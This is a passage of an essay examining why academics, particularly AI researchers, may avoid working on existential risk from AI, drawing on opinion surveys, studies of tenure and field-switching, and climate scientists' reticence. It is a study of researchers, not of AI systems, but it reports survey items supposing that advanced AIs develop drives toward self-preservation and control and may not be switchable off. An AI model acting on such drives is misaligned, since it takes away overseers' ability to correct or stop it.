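The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong. Across the survey, individual guesses were off by about 19 to 21 points on average, and the respondents who felt completely confident did worst. The width of the bands explains only part of this error. When Michael and colleagues asked whether governments should regulate NLP, the average guess was right, but 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than 20% agreed, when 41% did. Some of the people who fear a catastrophe may similarly underestimate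 how many others share their view. The stigma account is specifically about people who fear a catastrophe, but the average of 37% combines their guesses with everyone else's.

Knowing the true figure may not remove the fear, either. If 36% of a student's field finds a catastrophe plausible, 64% doesn't, and the chance that three randomly chosen reviewers include at least one sceptic is about 95%. A sceptical reviewer may still be fair, but the student can be nervous without being mistaken about anyone's opinions. The Metasurvey counts against stigma that rests on a misunderstanding of colleagues' views, but it has little bearing on stigma that rests on a correct estimate of how many disagree.

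The wording is also a problem, because neither statement mentions extinction. Someone who expects AGI to cure cancer could agree that understanding it should be a priority. "Plausible" doesn't mean likely, and 23% of respondents said both that an AI catastrophe was plausible and that NLP would do more good than harm in future. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison, and others that AI systems don't make decisions, since people choose how to build and use them. Michael and colleagues treat the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". They argue that comparing the answers with the guesses is still meaningful, because the same distortions should affect both.

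The survey's results come from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. About 58% of them were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and only 3% were in China, compared with 9%. More of them had heard about the survey on Twitter than anywhere else. Twitter users had probably seen more arguments about AGI than their colleagues had, which may have made them unusually good at guessing how divided the field was.

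The low response rate also affects the comparison, because respondents were guessing about all active authors while the "actual" figures describe only the 5% who took part. If the people who ignored the survey cared less about AGI, true agreement was below 58% and researchers were overestimating it, whereas the stigma account predicts that they would underestimate it.

### The reasons researchers gave

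Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers about the case for existential risk, recruiting them by cold-emailing people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2021. In Zoom calls of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented some of the claims behind the case and asked for their reactions. The worries about AI that interviewees mentioned were bias, privacy, surveillance, manipulation, military uses and misuse by companies and governments. About 76% had heard of AI safety and about 39% had heard of AI alignment, although Gates doubted that all of the 39% could have defined it.

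Severin Field later built a questionnaire out of 42 of these interviews. This was the survey of 111 experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He used the language model Claude to pull out the main objections, took the top nine, and reworded them as statements that other experts could accept or reject. Some of the statements favour concern about the risk, and others give the sceptics' reasons. The shares who agreed with the sceptical ones were:

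- 43% that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated;
- 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about;
- 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own;
- 35% that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly;
- 17% that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI, which helps to explain why so many considered it remote. These are ordinary technical and practical objections, and they tended to occur together. People who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that we could switch them off and that the risks were overstated. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern in NLP. Of those who thought AGI was important, 74% also thought that recent research had moved towards it, compared with 37% of those who didn't. If people were merely hiding their opinions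 out of fear, we wouldn't expect the opinions they stated to match their technical judgements so closely. But people can also adopt a whole set of views from the camp they belong to, and it's hard to tell from a survey whether they have.

Neither Gates's interviews nor Field's questionnaire was likely to reveal fear of colleagues. Gates asked people what they thought of an argument, and Field collected their objections to it. Fear of being laughed at by colleagues isn't an objection to an argument, and few people would volunteer it to a stranger over Zoom.

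Field also let his respondents comment on a short text about AI he had given them. One found in it only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another compared its forecasts to Ray Kurzweil's habit of extrapolating from computer hardware to human-level intelligence. Both had a reason for their scepticism, but they were also scornful. Scorn like this can make the honest disagreement of many researchers a source of fear for a few others.

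One of Field's results suggests otherwise. In his tables, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (his abstract has 78%), and academics agreed as often as the sample as a whole. Yet 42% said that AGI was too far away to worry about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as a war fought with autonomous weapons. Or they may have wanted somebody else to be concerned, which is easy to approve of and resembles the view Scott Alexander found among sceptics a decade earlier, that a couple of bright people should start on the problem.

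Still, 77% is high for a subject that is supposed to be disreputable. If those respondents believed few of their colleagues agreed with them, this would be a clear case of pluralistic ignorance. Field didn't ask them to guess how many colleagues agreed, so we can't tell whether it is.

### How much they knew about the arguments

Field also asked how well his respondents knew four concepts from AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, compared with 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The academics knew a little more than the other respondents about alignment and a little less about the other three. Field overstates the ignorance in his abstract, where he writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental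 convergence. In his results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

Experts can accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% accepted something close to it, that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Experts are also often unfamiliar with concepts closer to their own work. Some 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, an established but specialised tool of machine learning.

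Field suspects that scepticism about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Respondents who knew concepts from that research were more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the relationship was often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks were overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

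Field's sample included about ten safety researchers, who know these terms from their work and nearly all reject the idea that an off switch will always be enough. Only about 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so those ten could account for much of the contrast. People who are already worried also have more reason to read the literature, so worry may lead to familiarity rather than result from it.

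Field ran an experiment that could have settled the direction of causation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read, then asked again for their views on the nine statements. Three texts warned about dangerous technology: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents found Russell the most convincing. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the reading had any effect.

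If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the reading might have had a larger effect, but the test was weak. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and an experiment that small would miss a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is too little time to learn a research field.

Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. He notes that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, which would make the sample too worried and too well informed to be representative. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that paid for his study. The academics had a median of about five years' experience in machine learning, so the results reflect the views of doctoral students and young researchers more than those of senior professors.

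### What a "greatest worry" leaves out

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) asked AI researchers an open question for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, placing each answer in up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk came to 3.4%, less than hype.

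The figure for existential risk depends on which answers are included. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and had smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and the loss of human agency. One answer under safety reads "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", and its writer may well have had extinction in mind. All five categories, including existential risk, add up to 12%, which is too high because some answers are counted more than once and others are about today's systems. But the share of researchers who worry most about losing control of AI is probably higher than 3%.

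The question only ranks worries, so it can't show how worried anybody is. People can take a risk seriously without naming it as their greatest worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at more than 10% and one who thinks extinction impossible may both answer "misinformation", because it is already happening. In a survey by the organisation AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

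O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term risks in AI safety, and they take the answers as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology". It is fair to conclude that most respondents put other problems first, but not that they think extinction is impossible or work on it foolish, and 51% of them agreed that AGI is inevitable.

People's expectations of AGI did affect what they worried about. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't think it inevitable were far more likely to name hype, at 10% compared with 2%. This again looks like honest disagreement about what the technology will do. Still, the great majority of those who thought AGI inevitable named something other than existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

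The low figure makes it unlikely that many researchers worry most about human extinction but hide it from colleagues. Such researchers would have much less reason to hide it in a text box on a university survey, so if there were many of them, more should have written it down. Many researchers could still think extinction possible, worry more about other things, and find the subject embarrassing to raise.

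This was by far the largest of these surveys, but its response rate was no better. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site between 2020 and early 2024. The response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and fewer than 4% of those invited answered the question about their greatest worry. The survey was only in English, and it included scientists who merely apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. Their survey asked a lot about responsibility and unequal harms, so it may have attracted people who care most about those, just as Field's may have attracted people who care about catastrophe. They collected the answers in June and July 2024 but published this analysis in March 2026, by which time AI had changed a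 great deal.

### Asking about reputation directly

In 2023, Yingling and colleagues surveyed university faculty about unidentified aerial phenomena (UFOs), another subject with a poor reputation. They asked directly about reputational fear. A direct question can distinguish professors who see nothing in the subject from those who would like to investigate it but expect colleagues to mock them.

Neither the Metasurvey's statements nor Field's nine cover career worries, and the open question from University College London was about AI rather than the respondent's own career. The survey on research with human participants did cover career worries, but such research isn't disreputable in the way that UFO research is.

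Direct questions have their own weakness, because people don't always know or admit why they avoid something. A professor who never got round to the work might use fear of colleagues as an excuse, while one who prides himself on his independence might be too embarrassed to admit to it. Survey answers could therefore overstate or understate the fear, and these errors may not cancel out.

A survey could combine the two methods by asking professors whether they would think less of a colleague who published on extinction from AI, and what share of their department would. Suppose the average guess was 60% but only 15% said they would. The fear would then be real but out of date, and publishing the result might reduce it. If both figures were 60%, the fear would be justified. If both were 15%, something else would have to explain why so few senior scientists took part. Comparing answers before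 and after tenure would show whether job security makes people less afraid.

Some professors who are prejudiced would deny it in a survey, but an experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers one of two versions of the same technical paper, identical except that one includes a paragraph giving human extinction as the motive. If that version got lower scores, the difference would directly measure the penalty for including the paragraph.

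## Tenure, publication and the price of changing field

Even an alignment paper that never mentions extinction can do badly because its author is new to the subject. Scientists are penalized for entering almost any unfamiliar field, even a respectable one. The reputational cost of working on existential risk is whatever a professor loses beyond that usual penalty, so we need a rough estimate of the penalty before attributing any loss to the subject's bad name.

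### The cost of entering any new field

Ryan Hill and colleagues estimated the penalty for changing field in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). They compared the journals cited in each paper with those its author had cited before. A paper scores 0 if it cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if there is no overlap. (The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of citation counts.) Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers furthest from it.

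The penalty is large, and Hill and colleagues found it in nearly every field they examined. But these figures compare two extremes, and most professors who moved into alignment wouldn't change their research that much. A specialist in reinforcement learning who starts to study reward hacking will still cite many of the same papers, though a database researcher would have to make a bigger change.

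The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, had an earlier version of the pivot penalty study assessed. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer argued that the study says too little about the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals accept might explain some of the penalty. The reviewer also questioned using journals instead of fields to measure how far researchers move. This matters for alignment because much of the technical work appears at the same conferences as other machine learning. A move from image recognition to alignment could look short by this measure and still require learning a new set of problems. Early alignment work that drew on philosophy and web forums would look very distant.

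COVID-19 is a useful comparison because working on it carried no stigma. Hill and colleagues found that scientists who came to it from distant fields were still penalized compared with those from nearby fields. Many scientists moved anyway. They thought the problem was urgent, their colleagues approved, and funders paid for the work. Computer scientists considering existential risk in 2014 had much less of all three, so we can't tell from the comparison which one they missed most. But it suggests that the ordinary penalty for changing field wouldn't have kept nearly everyone out by itself.

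Scientists can be penalised for changing field even before they have much of a reputation or network to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply to a doctoral programme outside their earlier discipline are already at a disadvantage. The students' later records suggest that prejudice against outsiders isn't the reason. If admissions committees had held outsiders to an unfairly high standard, the few they admitted should have done better than their classmates, but they were less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptional work. Departments may have supported them badly, but the committees may also have had reason to be cautious.

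### Late credit for unusual work

Hill and colleagues measured how far a paper departed from its author's previous work. A paper can also be new to science as a whole, and then much of the problem is timing.

One sign of this kind of novelty is a reference list that combines journals nobody has cited together before. In 2001, Peter Klein and colleagues showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts directly on an enzyme involved in controlling genes. Their paper connected two bodies of research that were rarely combined, and nine of the 861 pairs of journals in its reference list were new. This was enough to put it in the most novel 1% of its field that year.

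About 660,000 research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large citation database, cite enough journals to be scored for novelty. In the first three years, the most novel 1% were less likely than conventional papers to be among the most cited, but by the fourth year they were ahead. Over fifteen years, their odds of reaching the top 1% by citations were 57% higher than those of comparable conventional papers. This advantage came from citations in other fields. Within their own fields, they were at a disadvantage for the first seven years and never gained a clear advantage.

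Such slow recognition could hurt an assistant professor, because the outside professors who assess her for tenure mostly come from her own field. If she publishes a highly novel paper in her second year, its total citations may look respectable when they write their assessments about four years later, but it will probably still lag in citations from her own field. A department that waited another decade might judge her quite differently.

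Journal editors seem to undervalue novel papers too. The most novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations to their recent articles) was about 17% lower than that of journals publishing comparable conventional papers. Unlike the admissions committees' decisions, the editors' decisions look mistaken in light of later results, since the novel papers were more likely to become great successes than one would expect from where they were published.

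A tenure committee could still have a sensible reason to prefer conventional work. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being among the least cited tenth rather than in the middle of the range. A department that can't dismiss someone for the next thirty years may care more about avoiding failures than about finding a rare success.

These delays may be shorter in AI. The 2001 papers come from every science, and machine learning moves faster than most. Transformer contrasts AI, where experiments are quick, with biology and astrophysics, where getting one publishable result can take an entire doctorate. A useful alignment method could therefore be cited before its author comes up for tenure. A paper about systems that don't exist yet might take much longer to be cited, because nobody can use its results until those systems exist.

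### What professors do before and after tenure

If academics are cautious because they want tenure, they should become bolder after getting it. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, looked for this change among 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. They tracked each person's publications for five years before and after the decision.

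Output rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. This pattern held whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so age can't be the reason. Researchers from similar doctoral programmes who went to Europe or to American government laboratories did not show this pattern. After tenure, output stayed high in laboratory-based disciplines and fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science.

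After tenure, a smaller share of professors' papers were among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year, but a larger share combined earlier research in unusual ways. A professor's most cited paper in the eleven years studied tended to come before tenure, and the most unusual one after it. This is roughly what defenders of tenure hope for, since people with secure jobs take more risks and so fail more often.

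But novelty rose gradually, with no obvious jump at tenure. If academics had been holding back risky ideas for fear of being refused tenure, we might expect many of those ideas to appear soon after they got it. Papers take a year or two to write, though, which would blur a sudden change, and people may grow more adventurous for reasons unrelated to tenure. Tripodi and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational and can't establish that tenure caused the shift.

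The study also grouped each professor's papers into topics by their shared references. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of professors took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped an old one. Almost none switched completely. They tended to keep most of their existing topics and add something new.

Surprisingly, papers on the new topics were more likely to become hits than papers the same professors published after tenure on their old topics, though neither matched the old topics' record before tenure. This does not necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because Tripodi and colleagues could compare results only for the roughly 5,000 people who had managed to start a new topic, and many of those topics may have been close to the old ones. Old topics also become less productive, so a professor considering alignment should compare it with what her present research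 will produce from now on, which may be less than it produced earlier in her career.

Tripodi and colleagues show that tenured professors are willing to try new things. But the study counts a chemist who adds a fashionable topic the same way as one who adds a ridiculed topic, so it doesn't show whether tenured professors are willing to take on disreputable work.

### What tenure is worth in the decision

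A simple calculation helps to separate these costs. Suppose an assistant professor has a 70% chance of tenure if she keeps to her present subject and a 60% chance if she switches to existential risk. These figures are invented. Let T stand for what tenure is worth to her, meaning the difference between her life with it and her life after a refusal. The switch then costs her

(0.70 − 0.60) × T = 0.10 × T,

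or a tenth of what tenure is worth. If she values tenure at ten years' salary, she loses the equivalent of one year's.

Only part of this drop from 70% to 60% is due to stigma. Suppose that moving to computational biology, which is as far from her earlier work as existential risk is, would lower her chance to 63%. Then seven of the ten percentage points come from changing field, and the other three come from the reputation of existential risk. An observer who sees only the total drop could easily blame all of it on prejudice.

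Once an academic has tenure, she no longer risks being denied it for changing field. She may still lose grants and honours, her students may find it harder to get jobs, and her papers may do worse because she is new to the subject. Suppose these other losses add up to 6 on a scale where tenure is worth 100, and the risk to tenure adds another 10. She then loses 16 by switching before tenure and 6 by switching afterwards. If she values the work at 10, she should wait for tenure and then switch.

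If many professors were in her position, we would see a cluster of them entering the subject shortly after tenure. If the remaining costs were 40 instead of 6, tenure would lower the total only from 50 to 40, and few people would value the work highly enough for that reduction to change their decision. Professors who think the risk is negligible would value the work at close to zero and stay out both before and after tenure.

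The chance of tenure in computer science may well be higher than 70%. Figures from various universities range from about 65% at Harvard to 90% at the University of British Columbia. A doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley, discussing academic careers with other effective altruists, guessed that the rate at leading computer science departments was near 80%. He thought the hard part was getting hired.

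He also thought a typical assistant professor could spend part of her time on a less popular topic and still get tenure, as long as somebody in the department or elsewhere cared about it. If he is right, the effect on her chances of tenure depends heavily on how much of her research she moves to the new topic. One student's project on alignment might barely affect them, while a complete switch could lower them by much more than the ten points in the example.

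### Reviewers, hiring committees and caution before tenure

He was replying to an MIT bioengineering student who worked on catastrophic biological risks and was much more pessimistic. The student thought academics could do almost nothing directly useful until they got tenure, which took 10 to 15 years of doctoral study, temporary posts and junior faculty work, and that by then their chosen problem might no longer matter. The student had also heard that changing one's research "story" along the way would hurt on the job market.

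The two were describing different fields. A biologist's career can depend on a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, whereas a machine learning researcher can also earn respect with a popular preprint or widely used software. The Berkeley student's account is more relevant to AI, but neither had been through a tenure review.

Complaints about reviewers are mostly about what kind of work gets published. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post followed by a long argument in the comments, one critic objected that academics have to publish, and so concentrate on work they can do with current machine learning systems and on parts of the problem they can solve quickly. He thought the important work was slower and more uncertain. Reviewers could have this effect without any contempt for existential risk, since the same pressure would discourage a ten-year project on databases.

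The post itself was more favourable to universities. It argued that AI safety problems were too vague, which might be keeping away extraordinary researchers who already considered them important. It also argued that academic publication would force people to state the problems properly. One reader suggested that the safety community design an equivalent of ImageNet, the image recognition contest that established deep learning's reputation, and let academics compete in it.

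Another commenter replied that interpretability had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, yet companies had made a disproportionate share of the progress, and he named Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The original poster answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. They were partly arguing about how broadly to define interpretability. Still, if professors lacked only clear problems, we would expect more of them to have joined Olah's line of work once he had made it reasonably clear.

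Computing power may explain why they didn't. Adam Gleave and Krueger both described an obstacle other than stigma. "Computer science in academia is not structured to support that," Gleave told Transformer, referring to the cost of training the most advanced models. Krueger said many researchers felt they had to be in industry to work on such models.

The post's author did recognise a problem with talking about extinction. When he first heard the argument, he felt "Pascal mugged", meaning pressured to act by a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He thought people could make the case for AI safety without that argument. A reviewer who feels the same way may reject the argument on its merits, which would not be stigma. It would be stigma if the reviewer distrusted the rest of the paper because of it.

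Krueger's hiring is a counterexample to the strongest claims that academics are punished for working on existential risk from AI. In *AI x-risk reduction*, he announced that he had obtained a tenure-track post at Cambridge and explained why he preferred academia to industry. He was publicly open about his purpose, and he had seven doctoral students there before he returned to Montreal.

Krueger's success doesn't show that hiring committees were fair to everyone. He had a doctorate from a leading deep learning group, and a committee could have hired him for his machine learning research while ignoring or tolerating his views on extinction. Committees might have been less tolerant of candidates with weaker records. To detect a penalty, we would need to compare candidates with similar publications but different stated motives, including those who never got an interview.

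### Why tenured professors did not move sooner

Professors who had tenure by 2010 had job security years before existential risk from AI became a respectable subject. If fear of losing a job had been the main obstacle, they should have been the first large group to take it up, but only a few did, such as Stuart Russell.

Perhaps tenure came too late to help. The academics who would have used it to study unpopular questions may have already left after the doctorate, failed to get hired, or gradually come to share their colleagues' interests. Hiring seems the most likely stage for this to happen. Berkeley alone has taken in about 50 AI doctoral students in a single year, and leading departments appoint few professors. When many good candidates compete for one post, a mild distaste for someone's topic can decide who gets it.

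People who worried about extinction also chose to stay out of academia. The MIT student advised young effective altruists, almost without exception, not to seek faculty posts. Krueger wrote that many people working on existential risk thought industry was the better choice because it offered more resources and fewer other duties, and because they expected companies to build the most powerful systems and could hope to influence those companies from inside. Universities may therefore have ended up with few worried professors partly because people with these concerns saw better options elsewhere.

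Selection doesn't explain everything, though. The professors whom Tripodi and colleagues followed had all passed the same selection, and two thirds of them still took up something new, so the tenure system hadn't left them unable to change.

The Berkeley student offered a different explanation for computer science. He thought junior and senior professors work on different things mainly because different topics were popular when they were students. He hadn't noticed many professors changing direction after tenure, although he said he had never studied the question. That impression is compatible with the tenure study, since a professor who adds one topic and keeps the rest may look unchanged to colleagues. If his explanation is right, many senior professors ignored existential risk out of unfamiliarity and habit rather than fear, because nobody around them was working on it when they were starting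 out.

Tripodi and colleagues point to earlier research which found that scientists often turn to topics they know less well after winning a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal. Russell, too, was among the best-known people in AI when he took up existential risk. This is evidence against the possibility that senior scientists stay in their field because they have more to lose, with newspapers reporting their foolish remarks while few people notice a student's mistakes. If that kept them in place, the most eminent should move least.

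Prizewinners are unusual, however, because they have few honours left to win. A successful professor of 50 may still hope for election to an academy, which depends on the good opinion of people she has known for decades. That hope could make her more cautious than a student or a laureate. None of the studies of tenure and prizes tests this directly, and the hope of election would be a rather weak reason to ignore a danger she believed in.

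Concern for students is a better explanation for why professors seem uninterested in existential risk, because it doesn't depend on professors being timid about their own careers. Students take their adviser's topic into their own job searches. An adviser who wanted to protect them might give them a safer topic and work on existential risk alone, at weekends. She would publish little on it and would look uninterested to outsiders.

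Krueger's seven students at Cambridge are evidence that some people wanted to work on alignment with an adviser who was frank about it. But they chose him knowing this, whereas a mid-career professor already has students who came for something else. Many computer science students go to companies, where a hiring manager may care more about their programming than about their adviser's opinions. The concern should therefore weigh most on professors whose students want academic posts.

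For those students, the adviser's own position in the new field may matter a great deal. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, a recommendation letter from someone who had already published in the target discipline appeared to reduce the applicants' disadvantage by about three quarters. The evidence is only suggestive and comes from doctoral admissions, but hiring committees may well respond to letters similarly. In 2014 very few senior academics published on existential risk from AI, so a student entering the subject would have struggled to find one to write such a letter. A tenured professor who moved into the subject could have written these letters for later students, but only after publishing on it for some years, and her current students would have been looking for jobs in the meantime.

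## The fear of being called an alarmist

Tenure protects a professor's job, but colleagues can still hold it against her if she predicts a catastrophe that never comes. Climate scientists have argued about this problem for decades, because they also had to decide how strongly to warn people about harm that hadn't happened yet.

### Why silence is safer

Suppose a machine learning professor warns that AI could kill everyone, and twenty years later it hasn't. People can quote the warning at her for the rest of her career. If she says nothing and disaster strikes, few people will blame her in particular, because thousands of other researchers will have said nothing too.

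A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose she cares only about her standing. A false alarm would cost her 20 points, and a warning that proved right would earn her 50. If nobody warned and disaster struck, the profession would lose 100 points, which 1,000 researchers would share equally, so her own loss would be 0.1. If p is the probability of disaster, she does better by speaking only if

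50p − 20(1 − p) > −0.1p,

which means that p must be above about 29%. At 10%, speaking would cost her 13 points on average, and silence a hundredth of a point. If she were the only person who could have given the warning, all 100 points of blame would fall on her, and she would speak at anything above 12%.

Extinction makes the incentives worse, since nobody would be left to praise the people who gave warnings or blame those who didn't. A scientist who cared only about her reputation would have no reason to speak, however likely she thought the disaster was, unless smaller accidents might prove her right first. Real scientists also care about staying alive, but that concern has to outweigh their fear of losing their reputations.

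A warning that people heed can also look like a false alarm. Price tells the story of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. The day before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold, and their managers at first recommended a delay. The managers gave way after a NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. If the managers had held firm, the shuttle might have flown safely on a warmer day, and nobody would have learned that Boisjoly was right.

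Price thinks warnings about AI should be held to the standard of an emergency room rather than a criminal court, a comparison borrowed from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one is much worse. Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting some guilty people go. A scientist who fears for her reputation will apply something closer to the court's standard to her own worries and keep quiet until she can prove them.

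The comparison with emergency rooms is a little too favorable to the people giving warnings. A hospital can usually find out within hours whether a patient is having a heart attack, so its false alarms do little harm. Nobody can check a warning about future AI that quickly, and people who hear many such warnings may stop listening.

### Scientific reticence

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen recalled being questioned by a lawyer for American carmakers. Hansen had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The lawyer told him to name one glaciologist who agreed publicly. Hansen couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in his conversations and emails with the relevant scientists. He called their reluctance to voice that concern publicly "scientific reticence".

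Hansen suspected that scientists had learned to fear being called alarmist from cases like John Mercer's. In 1978 Mercer suggested that global warming could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that, before anyone knew who was right, people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. He also believed that scientists who played down the dangers did better at getting grants. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper. He thought that warnings may have brought more money to climate research as a whole, but that they didn't help the individuals who gave them.

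Hansen's best evidence is the reaction to his testimony to Congress in the late 1980s that strong, human-made warming had begun. A reporter for *Science* covered a conference in Amherst under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Participants told the reporter that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there, but they were bothered that a scientist was telling Congress things "that we are reluctant to say ourselves". We would expect this gap between private and public opinion if scientists feared for their reputations. But "probably there" is a weaker claim than Hansen's, so some of his colleagues may have objected to his certainty.

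In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists lean towards the less alarming estimate, partly because scientists value restraint and dispassion, which a dramatic conclusion seems to lack. They called this general tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

Sea level is the standard example. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The panel left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because it thought it couldn't yet estimate them. It said so openly, but many newspapers reported that scientists had lowered their forecast.

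Hansen thought the missing part would be the largest. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre in the decade to 2015 and that this amount would double every ten years. Over nine decades the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres, or about 5 metres. He admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time. If the amount doubled every twenty years instead, the total would be about half a metre.

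That sensitivity is also the best defence of the IPCC. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of its lead authors, said that many people had wanted the panel to extrapolate, but that "we don't know enough to give an answer". Leaving out a number nobody can calculate is different from choosing a low one out of fear. Hansen himself accepted that the IPCC's caution made its conclusions authoritative, and wanted a separate panel to say more in plain language.

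A few forecasts that proved too low don't show that scientists systematically understate danger, because scientists making honest mistakes would also sometimes guess too low. We would need to count the forecasts that proved too high as well. Even a clear pattern of low forecasts wouldn't show whether the cause was fear of colleagues' disapproval, a habit of careful inference, or models that lacked some of the physics.

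Hansen's account therefore helps explain how reticence could work, but it is weaker evidence of how common reticence is. It also applies only partly to AI. Hansen believed that most of the relevant scientists privately agreed with him, and they could all consult the same satellite measurements of melting ice. The surveys show that AI researchers disagree much more about the basic argument, so there is probably less unspoken agreement among them.

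### What advocacy costs with the public

Climate scientists also worry that the public will stop trusting them if they take sides. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this by showing more than 1,200 American adults a short biography and one Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Some people read a post that only reported evidence, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Others read a post that discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action in general, or recommended a particular policy.

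One of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson seemed as credible when he called for action as when he reported evidence, even if the action was cutting emissions from coal power plants. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. According to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, the drop was slight, and the researchers suspected that people were reacting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy.

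A single Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy. The experiment didn't cover newspaper articles, rallies or civil disobedience, and participants rated everything Wilson wrote as more scientific than political. He was also an older white man, and people may be less tolerant of advocacy by scientists who don't fit that stereotype. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study in his commentary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), but warned that scientists shouldn't take it as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

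Party politics is much more costly. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked about 1,700 Americans to rate invented scientists, each with a Twitter biography and a real tweet. The tweets ranged from strongly Democratic through neutral to strongly Republican. People found the neutral scientist the most credible. Compared with that scientist, the credibility of the others was lower by:

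- 7% for the moderate Democrat;
- 9% for the moderate Republican;
- 11% for the strong Democrat;
- 39% for the strong Republican.

Much of this was hostility to the other side. Democratic respondents rated the strongly Republican scientist 60% lower than the neutral one, while Republican respondents rated a moderately Republican scientist slightly higher than the neutral one. The results held up when Alabrese and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 new people.

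The researchers also asked 128 scientists to guess how much trust a scientist loses by posting political opinions, and paid a small bonus for a correct answer. The scientists guessed 30% on average, but the measured loss was 16.6%. Even that figure is high for most kinds of political post, because it includes the strongly Republican profile, without which the average would be about 9%. If the scientists were picturing a colleague with moderate opinions, they overestimated the penalty by even more. Many also reported that they hesitated to post their views, so some may be keeping quiet to avoid a loss that is smaller than they think.

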